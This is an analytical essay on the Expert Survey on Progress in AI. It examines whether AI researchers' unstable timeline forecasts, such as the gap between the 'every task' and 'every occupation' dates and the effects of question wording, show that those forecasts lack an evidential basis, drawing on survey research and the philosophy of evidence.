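# Whether unstable survey answers show that AI researchers' forecasts lack an evidential basis

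## The surveys of AI researchers and what they ask

Since 2016, researchers have run large surveys asking people who publish on artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect the world. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

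Some of its results seem inconsistent. Respondents asked when machines could do every occupation gave dates about 70 years later than those asked when machines could do every task. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, varied with the wording of the question. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the group's forecast of when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

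People with good evidence for a forecast would presumably give more stable answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, responds to the objection that even experts have "no valid technical basis" for predictions about AI. She concedes that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but defends collecting them. Forecasts can be unreliable and still rest on some evidence, so it is not obvious that the instability shows the researchers have none. Judging that requires knowing what the researchers answered and how the published dates were derived from their answers.

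### Who answers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, mostly conferences, where the field publishes most of its work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that for the first round the organisers contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two rounds. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses.

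| Round | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on "every task" | Answers on "every occupation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The last two columns are smaller than the third because each respondent receives only part of the questionnaire. (The 2016 figures in those columns are counts before data cleaning.)

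A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. The more serious danger is that people with strong opinions reply more often. To limit this, the organisers described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The organisers found that most such characteristics had no significant association with the forecasts, but respondents and non-respondents may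 still differ in opinion in ways that were not measured.

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with a cause did not dominate the sample. It also means that most of the forecasts come from people who work on AI but have not closely studied when it will reach human level.

Grace (2025) described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon" in the FAQ posted on 31 October 2025, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still relies on the 2023 round for its survey-based date for the arrival of human-level AI. The latest available answers in the series are therefore three years old.

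### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of two questions about when machines will outperform people at all work. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it "better and more cheaply" than people.

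In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, both questions came with instructions to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. A researcher who expects hospitals to keep employing human surgeons long after machines surpass them should not give a later date for that reason.

The two questions differ in context as well as in the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when five jobs will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and one they expect to be among the last automated.

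Both definitions are demanding. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding one, defining HLMI as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues (2017) pointed out that such a definition should, other things equal, produce earlier dates. Forecasts of "human-level AI" can therefore differ between surveys even when the experts agree.

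### From three answers to one curve

For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the organisers set the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents fill in how many years it will take to reach each one. In the fixed-years format, the organisers set the years, which for HLMI in 2023 were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and respondents fill in the probabilities. The organisers randomly assign each respondent to one format, with equal odds, for the whole survey.

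Three points leave most years without a probability, so the analysts fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. A gamma curve is a cumulative probability curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another for how far it stretches out in time. Since two parameters cannot usually match three points exactly, the analysts in 2016 chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

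The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these individual curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and there are n respondents, then

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date, or timeline, is the year in which F reaches 50%.

Suppose that only two people answer the HLMI question. Ana gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. Ben expects everything to take five times as long, so he answers 15, 100 and 332 years for the same probabilities. Apart from rounding, these answers fall on the simplest kind of gamma curve, where the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m) and m is the person's own 50% point (20 for Ana, 100 for Ben). If Ana had received the fixed-years format and held the same view, she would have answered 29%, 50% and 75% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The two formats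 are equivalent in the sense that they sample different points on the same curve.

| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 232 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Neither Ana nor Ben believes the aggregate timeline of 41 years. Ana thinks the milestone will probably have arrived well before then, and Ben thinks it probably won't have. The aggregate is also earlier than the midpoint between their own dates, which is 60 years. The early part of the average curve comes mostly from Ana's forecast, while nearly all the doubt remaining beyond about a century comes from Ben's.

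Extreme answers also affect the average. In 2023 the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years. If Ben had said "never", the average would rise towards 50% as Ana became certain, but would not reach it on any timescale of interest.

Averaging curves in this way is one reasonable choice. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, and different choices can give different dates from the same answers. ESPAI's published curves also pool the two question formats. Grace and colleagues (2017) did this because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which format was more accurate.

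The 95% confidence band on the published curves shows how precisely the sample estimates the average view of researchers like those who replied. It does not measure how close that average is likely to be to the truth. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn that this does not mean respondents had come to agree.

### Different people, different versions

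AI Impacts says in the *FAQ* that most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, whom the software selects at random. Random selection makes comparisons between versions of a question informative, because two large random groups should differ only by chance in knowledge, temperament and everything else. If the groups receive different versions and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change of version caused the difference. When the versions have the same substance, the difference is a framing effect.

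No respondent contradicted themselves in such a comparison, because different people dated HLMI and FAOL, and different people used the two formats. If two versions of a question mean the same thing and every researcher would answer both consistently, the groups would agree. A large gap therefore implies that at least some researchers would have answered differently had they been given the other version, but it doesn't show which researchers or how many. An average gap of ten years could mean that everyone's answer would shift by ten years, or that one person in ten would shift by a hundred. The gap also doesn't show how someone would answer after seeing both versions together and noticing the mismatch. The inconsistency is between groups of answers, so inferring what any one researcher believes requires further assumptions.

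The questions about catastrophe are a partial exception, because they allow some comparisons between answers from the same person. In 2023 AI Impacts asked all respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Those who reached the end of the survey also received one of three versions of a more direct question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which 1,321, 661 and 655 people answered. Comparing the versions still means comparing different groups, but each person's direct answer can be compared with their own answer to the general question.

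Comparisons across years are also limited because AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round. Some people have answered more than once, but the published trend does not follow individuals, so a change in the aggregate could in principle reflect a change in who responded. This looks like a small problem for 2022 and 2023, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the earlier round, gave answers very similar to those of the full 2023 sample. Still, the 13-year shift is a difference between two samples and does not measure how individual researchers changed their forecasts.

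### Three related studies

A similar survey from outside the series, run by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, helps with some of these gaps. According to Grace and colleagues, it invited 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 took part. Like ESPAI, it covered the long-run effects of HLMI, so it provides data on a similar population between the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

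In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Karger and colleagues collected estimates of risks to humanity from 88 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The XPT therefore included far fewer AI specialists than ESPAI, but it is useful for comparing subject experts with practised forecasters.

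The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records, who answer new questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Because the panel is fixed, researchers can see whether an individual's forecast changed and what happened in the meantime.

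LEAP's members also write down their reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed contributed roughly equally to the variation in forecasts. An ESPAI aggregate curve combines the two without distinguishing them.

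## What it means for an opinion to rest on evidence

The argument from unstable answers to weak evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI researchers' answers change with features of the question that have no bearing on what will happen.
2. Their answers move over time more than the evidence does.
3. Opinion that is well grounded in evidence would do neither.
4. So these researchers' opinions have a weak evidential basis.

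Premise 1 holds only where two versions of a question are equivalent. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats are, because they elicit different points on the same curve. It is less clear that the HLMI and FAOL questions are equivalent. Grace and colleagues treat the gap between the answers as a framing effect only insofar as both questions refer to the same event, and they allow that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as that closely connected.

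Premise 2 requires a measure of how much evidence arrived that is independent of the forecasts, because the evidence may warrant a large shift in forecasts in a year of large advances. Most of the difficulty is in Premise 3, which is a general claim about how evidence and opinion are related.

Grace and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from the same findings. If seemingly unimportant changes in framing produce large changes in responses, they write, then "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". The word "even" matters because averaging many noisy guesses often gives a fairly accurate result. Suppose that respondent i gives the date

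xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where T is the true date, b is a push that the wording gives to everyone's answer, and eᵢ is that person's own error. If the personal errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging 1,714 answers makes them about 41 times smaller. Typical errors of 50 years would leave the average only about 1.2 years off. But a push of ten years stays at ten years however many people answer. Comparing two wordings reveals the difference between their pushes, so if the averages are 20 years apart, at least one must be wrong by ten years or more. The comparison doesn't show which.

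This is a claim about accuracy, which differs from evidential basis. A forecast can be right by luck, or wrong despite careful study of every relevant trend because the trends changed. Grace and colleagues also think that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses because they are familiar with the technology, which would be an odd view to hold if they thought the researchers had no evidence.

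### Four ways a basis can be weak

A respondent's evidential basis is the relevant evidence that they have and that shapes the opinion they report. It is strong only if good evidence exists and the respondent has it and uses it. The answer also has to express the resulting opinion faithfully. A failure at any of these points can make answers unstable.

Sometimes no good evidence exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? One standard method is to spread belief as evenly as possible over the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them. Dividing them into "toothpaste" and "anything else" gives 50%, while dividing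 them into "toothpaste", "animal" and "other" gives 33%, and neither division involves a mistake about the bag.

In other cases the information exists but respondents lack it. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, used surveys that had asked the same Americans in 1972 and 1976 for their views on four economic issues and for the positions of the presidential candidates. Among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, the correlation between their own views in the two years was 0.88. Among those who placed them correctly on none, it was 0.36. The candidates' positions were public, but many people did not know them. (A candidate's position is hardly evidence that a policy is good, so the parallel with forecasting is loose. It is still the sort of information from which many people work out what they think.)

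People can also have relevant information and not use it. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) describes a teacher who told an interviewer in May that the country needed more government spending because education was in crisis. In June the same teacher favoured cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. The teacher presumably still remembered the problems in schools, but each answer drew on only part of what the teacher believed.

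Finally, respondents may use their evidence well but report the resulting opinion badly. Achen (1975) argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that this was the usual case in political surveys. A voter with a steady, moderate view of foreign aid has to decide at each interview what a vague question means and which of a few response categories comes closest to that view. The voter may decide differently from one interview to the next even though the view hasn't changed.

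In all four cases, an observer sees answers that vary for no good reason. Freeder and colleagues call part of this difficulty an "observational equivalence problem", meaning that random variation in how a survey measures opinions looks the same as random variation in the opinions themselves. To tell the cases apart, the observer needs to see something more, such as what happens when the conditions change.

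| Where the basis is weak | Example | What should make answers steadier |
|---|---|---|
| No good evidence exists | The stranger's bag | New evidence about the bag |
| Respondents lack the evidence | Voters who don't know the candidates' positions | Giving them the information |
| Respondents don't use what they have | The teacher | Time to think, and prompts to consider both sides |
| The answer reports the opinion badly | A steady view and a vague question | Clearer questions, or an average over several |

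These explanations also have different practical consequences. If the problem is AI Impacts' questions, better questions would get better forecasts from the same researchers. If the researchers lack evidence that somebody else has, the survey should go to the people who have it. But if no good evidence about the date of HLMI exists, neither change would help much.

### Balance, weight and resilience

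Suppose someone has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads. A second coin has never been tossed and may be biased to any degree in either direction. A sensible person would say the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for each coin, but the thousand tosses support only the first answer.

Philosophers distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight. Balance is how far the evidence favours one possibility over another, and it is even for both coins. Weight is how much relevant evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the idea of weight in 1921, calling it "weight of argument". He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because lawyers usually mean balance when they speak of the weight of evidence.

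The weight of evidence behind a probability affects how much new evidence changes it. If every degree of bias in a coin was equally likely before the first toss, then after h heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

| Further tosses | Coin tossed 1,000 times | Coin never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One head | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Ten heads in a row | 50.5% | 91.7% |

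Opinions about the coins differ in what the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resiliency. An opinion is resilient if further relevant information would change the probability only a little. The philosopher James M. Joyce also distinguishes weight from balance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he represents the difference between the coins by describing belief about the well-tested coin with the single number 0.5 and belief about the untested coin with the whole range from 0 to 1.

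AI Impacts asks for single numbers, so two respondents with very different amounts of evidence can give identical answers. The spread of a respondent's curve doesn't reveal the weight of evidence either. A physicist asked when a particular atom with a half-life of 20 years will decay would give the same three answers as Ana, the imaginary respondent whose 50% point for HLMI was 20 years away. The physicist's curve is wide because decay is random, but it rests on excellent evidence, and further measurements would hardly change it.

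Resilience is also an imperfect sign of weight. Someone who decided long ago that all coins are fair, and who ignores the results of tosses, has a perfectly resilient 50% estimate for heads. Achen cites W. Lance Bennett's argument that uninformed citizens may hold stable opinions because their lack of information leaves them open to symbolic appeals by political leaders. So even if AI researchers had given the same dates in every survey, that would not have proved that the dates rested on evidence.

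These distinctions affect premise 2. When evidence is thin, a well-reasoned opinion should change a lot as more comes in. Going from 50% to 67% after the first toss of the untested coin is the correct response. A large shift in timelines after major advances in AI might show that researchers had little evidence beforehand and responded properly to the new evidence. Going from 50% to 95% after one toss would instead be volatility, which is movement beyond what the evidence warrants. People can make this mistake in using evidence whether they have a lot of it or a little.

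Premise 1 concerns something that resilience doesn't cover. The wording of a question about HLMI is not information about when HLMI will arrive, so an answer that changes with the wording isn't changing because of evidence. Thin evidence might still make such changes more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Chandler that someone who knows nothing about a quantity cannot treat it neutrally under every description. If a researcher knows only that a milestone will take between 10 and 100 years, treating each number of years as equally likely gives a 50% chance within 55 years. But the researcher could instead think about speed, the fraction of the remaining work that the field completes each year, which must be between 1/100 and 1/10. Treating each speed as equally likely gives a 50% chance within about 18 years. The two dates are 37 years apart, even though the researcher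 has the same information in both cases.

Defenders of ranges reply that the researcher should not have picked a single probability curve. On their view, evidence this thin supports a wide range of curves, so respondents who must give exact numbers have to choose within that range more or less arbitrarily. The wording of a question could easily affect their choice. This gives the argument from instability some support, because it explains how a lack of evidence could produce framing effects in reasonable people.

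A wide range can also come from conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, a person who hears both has more evidence than someone who has heard nothing, but may be just as unable to settle on a probability of heads. Researchers who see rapid progress in some areas of AI and persistent failures in others could be in the same position.

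### Why people give different answers to the same question

Survey researchers studied unstable answers long before ESPAI. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that such results occur because many respondents have no meaningful opinion on the question. He thought they pick an option almost at random because they don't want to disappoint the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Zaller and Feldman point out that Converse meant this extreme form of the claim to apply only to highly abstract issues.

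Achen's reply was that people do have stable opinions and vague questions conceal them. In the simplest version of this idea, a person's answer is the sum of a true opinion, which never changes, and a random error, which is new at each interview. The correlation between answers at two interviews is then

r = V(opinion) / [V(opinion) + V(error)]

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread across the population. Freeder and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 for single economic questions asked in 1972 and 1976. If opinions were completely fixed, that figure would mean that the errors varied about 1.3 times as much as the opinions did. The same 0.43 could also arise with perfectly clear questions and people who changed their minds. Achen estimated the size of the error from surveys that had questioned the same people three times, and attributed nearly all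 the inconsistency to the questions. Zaller and Feldman object that nobody had explained what this "error" consisted of, so that the term was mostly another name for variation without a known cause.

If Achen is right that vague questions cause the instability, well-informed people should be about as unstable as others. Earlier tests of this had given mixed results. In the 1972–76 survey, Freeder and colleagues found that the correlation between answers over time rose only from 0.57 among people with the least general political knowledge to 0.67 among those with the most. Knowing where the candidates stood made much more difference. Across six sets of four economic questions from American and British surveys, the average correlation was 0.82 for people who placed the candidates or parties correctly on every issue and 0.34 for those who placed them correctly on none. These figures average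 over four questions, which should remove much of the error that vague wording produces. Individuals were also steadier on the issues where they knew the positions than on those where they didn't.

Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability comes from the opinions themselves. They don't claim that knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable, because people may learn those positions because they care about the issue. Still, their results are strong evidence against the idea that vague questions explain nearly all of the instability.

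Zaller and Feldman's own explanation is that people usually don't have a single, ready-made opinion on an issue. They have a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and these often conflict. When asked a question, they average over the considerations that are in mind at that moment, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently.

If a researcher has ten considerations about the timing of HLMI, six pointing to an early date and four to a late one, and only one comes to mind at random in each interview, the researcher will give opposite answers in two interviews 48% of the time. If all ten come to mind each time, the answer won't change. This account therefore predicts that people who have thought hard about a question will give more stable answers. Few ESPAI respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI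 would arrive.

To test the idea, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked people about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans, and recorded what went through their minds. Among those asked to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some conflict on each issue. Among those asked immediately after answering what had come to mind, the thoughts they listed correlated at about 0.7 with their answers. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that this fits the theory but isn't conclusive, because people might list thoughts that justify an answer they have just given.

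The account also explains why the context of a question can push a whole group in one direction. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of one group of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. In another group, which was first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73% said they would. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind. Similarly, AI Impacts asks one group of researchers about particular jobs before asking about FAOL, but doesn't do so before asking the other group about HLMI. The two groups could therefore have different considerations in mind even if they know the same things.

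None of these explanations transfers directly to AI forecasts. A forecast, unlike an opinion about what a government should do, has a correct answer, so the considerations behind it are pieces of evidence. The political studies also followed the same people over time, whereas the ESPAI findings compare different groups. This second difference matters especially for Converse's explanation, because if researchers answered at random regardless of the wording, two large groups would produce nearly the same average and there would be no framing effect to explain. Non-attitudes can produce a gap only if the wording influences the answers of people who have them, for instance by suggesting which years or probabilities are reasonable. Susceptibility to wording also doesn't show by itself that someone has no real opinion, since Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that such effects occur among sophisticated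 respondents too.

### Arbitrary values in a sensible order

Some answers are arbitrary in one respect and orderly in another. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might decide whether they really bought the product.

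Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For most of the products, the top group offered around three times as much as the bottom group. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a similar share valued a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. The students knew which products they preferred without knowing what each was worth to them in dollars.

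Missing information does not seem to explain this. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Afterwards, the first group wanted 40 cents on average to listen again, and the second wanted 60 cents. Everyone knew what the noise was like, and more experience with it did not reduce the difference. Even so, people sensibly asked for more money when the noise would last longer.

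Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A suggested price of $25 falls within both ranges, so it can lead the person to accept or refuse. Once the person has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, they must value the rare one at more than that, and their later answers follow from the first.

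Unfamiliar units don't excuse unstable answers about AI timelines, since researchers know how long a year is. They do excuse instability in hearing experiments, where people who rate the loudness of tones without a reference tone use very different numbers, though the ratios between one person's numbers are fairly stable. That variation is harmless because nobody knows what a loudness of 100 means. Ariely and colleagues argue that people do know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures, and they found the same pattern when people answered in seconds instead of money.

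If AI researchers' dates behave like these prices, the years they give for milestones could be largely arbitrary even though their judgement of the order is sound. But an orderly set of answers from one person is weak evidence of sound judgement, because anyone who remembers an earlier answer can make the later ones fit it. The students' preference for the keyboard is more convincing because it held whichever random number they started from. AI forecasts could be tested in a similar way, by checking whether groups of researchers who receive different versions of a question, and give very different dates, still put the milestones in the same order.

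## Automating all tasks and automating all occupations

In all three published rounds of ESPAI, researchers expected full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues give these dates in their 2025 paper:

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
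| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The original report on the 2016 round put FAOL 122 years ahead, which would be 2138. The 2025 paper gives 2136 in its text and 2138 in its appendix.)

The raw answers rule out the possibility that this gap comes from a few people who think full automation will never happen and whose very late answers hold down the average curve. Adamczewski reports the 2023 answers of researchers who gave a number of years for each probability. At least 85% of those asked about HLMI put their 50% point within 50 years, while at least half of those asked about FAOL put it 70 or more years away. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views. So at least 35% or so of researchers would have said 50 years or less for HLMI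 and 70 years or more for FAOL.

The gap also appears within regions. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104. Those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74 and 169 years.

### Why the dates look incoherent

The dates are in the wrong order as well as far apart. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and deciding when to stop. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all of the surgeon's tasks, and everyone else's. An occupation is even called a task in the survey's definition of FAOL, which requires that machines "could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply".

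HLMI also includes tasks that are nobody's job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) therefore points out that HLMI logically has to come after FAOL, if they don't arrive together. For any year t,

P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t)

because every future in which machines can do all tasks by year t is also one in which they can do all occupations by then. The aggregate forecasts break this rule by a wide margin. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, and Adamczewski's figures show the curve for FAOL reaching only 20% in 2051.

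The reversal appears in forecasts for single jobs. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance that AI researchers' work could be automated within 50 years, but an even chance of HLMI, which includes everything AI researchers do, within 40. In 2023 the dates for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues also report a smaller anomaly among the 39 narrower tasks in that round, where the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. That may not be a contradiction, since HLMI only requires machines to outdo human workers, and few human workers could solve such a problem on request.

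In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, the blogger thezvi writes that the contrast between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations "makes no sense". If both dates were right, people would have machines that outperform them at every task but would be unable to automate every job for another 69 years.

### What the wording can explain

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Researchers who expect a disaster might therefore give a later date for FAOL even if they regard the two milestones as the same event. It is possible to work out roughly how likely the disaster would have to be. If d is the probability of a major disruption, then

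P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ (1 − d) × P(HLMI by 2051, given no disruption)

The left side is about 20% and the last term is at least 50%, so d must be at least 60%. Researchers would have to see, on average, at least a 60% chance that a war, pandemic or collapse will seriously disrupt science within 28 years. Few people are that pessimistic, so the missing instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

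Katja Grace and her collaborators tested new survey questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. In the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 round, they say their experience testing questions suggests two other possible misreadings. Respondents may think of physical manipulation when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. They may also take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the instructions say otherwise. Grace and colleagues do not say how common either misreading was, and the journal version's discussion of the gap leaves out both.

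The first suggestion fits poorly with what respondents said about the last jobs to go. In 2023 the people answering about FAOL each named an occupation that they expected to be among the last. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories, and the five most common were:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
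| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The list includes some healthcare work that requires manual skill, but not construction or repair. Respondents also expected AI researchers to be automatable later than surgeons. If the last jobs to be automated are in computing and science, excluding physical work would hardly bring forward the expected date of full automation.

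The adoption reading is more plausible. Unlike "high-level machine intelligence", "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy rather than a machine. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defines the term by what machines could do, but the question itself is worded "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor". A respondent reading quickly could easily take this as a question about when people will stop working.

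However, the same respondents gave early dates for some jobs. The 2016 medians for an even chance of automation were 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople. Respondents who were thinking about adoption would have had to expect firms to replace these workers very quickly. The adoption reading can explain the gap only if it affected answers about all occupations much more than answers about particular ones. This could have happened. thezvi suggests that the difference would make sense if respondents expected humans to bar machines from at least one job, which would be enough to prevent full adoption. But the most common answers about which occupation would be automated last were jobs in computing and science, where customers have no obvious reason to insist on a human.

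### Thinking about hard jobs first

Respondents in the FAOL group consider five jobs before estimating when FAOL will arrive, which may also affect their answers. The HLMI group gets no such list. According to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI questions came near the start of the 2016 questionnaire and the narrow tasks came later, so respondents had not yet seen examples.

AI Impacts concluded from the 2016 round that asking people about specific jobs "massively changes" their forecasts. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The respondents who considered specific jobs also answered a different final question, so either change could have caused the difference.

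AI Impacts' 2016 results give some indirect evidence that the list matters. The median respondent expected the last occupation to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being automatable in 50, 100 and 200 years. The medians for FAOL were 50, 90 and 200. It is reasonable for the two sets of dates to be close, since all occupations are automatable once the last one is, but this means that the FAOL date depends heavily on a date the respondent has just made up for a very hard job. The students in Ariely and colleagues' experiments similarly settled on one price and then made later prices fit it.

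A theory from psychology helps to explain why a list of hard jobs could change a forecast. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to account for the way that people's probabilities vary with how someone describes an event. On their account, a person comparing two possibilities, A and B, judges how strongly the evidence seems to support each. The probability of A is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

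where s stands for support. Support belongs to the description and not to the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can have different amounts. In particular, "unpacking" a category into its members tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities easier to imagine.

Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other people estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

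Under the theory, the chance a respondent gives FAOL by a given year depends on the support for two possibilities, that all occupations are automatable by then and that at least one is not. The remaining occupation might be surgeon, AI researcher, or whichever job the respondent thinks is hardest to automate, and listing these jobs unpacks the second possibility. Suppose that a researcher initially finds the two possibilities equally well supported, and so gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2060. If thinking about hard jobs triples the support for the second possibility, the chance of FAOL by 2060 falls to 25%, and the year by which the researcher gives FAOL a 50% chance moves later.

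Support theory predicts a gap in the right direction, but the observed gap seems too large for ordinary unpacking. Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, Adamczewski found that the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For the formula to produce that gap, the support for "not yet", relative to its rival, would have to grow about 21 times. In the experiment on causes of death, unpacking raised the total by about a quarter. The comparison is rough because one task concerned familiar statistics and the other a distant future, but a difference that large suggests that something besides unpacking is involved.

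Besides providing an example, the question about the last occupation may lead respondents to look for the hardest case, which must be solved before FAOL can arrive. HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but its question doesn't prompt respondents to look for it. A researcher who imagines typical tasks instead will give a date that is too early. That researcher would be failing to use knowledge they already have, like Zaller and Feldman's teacher.

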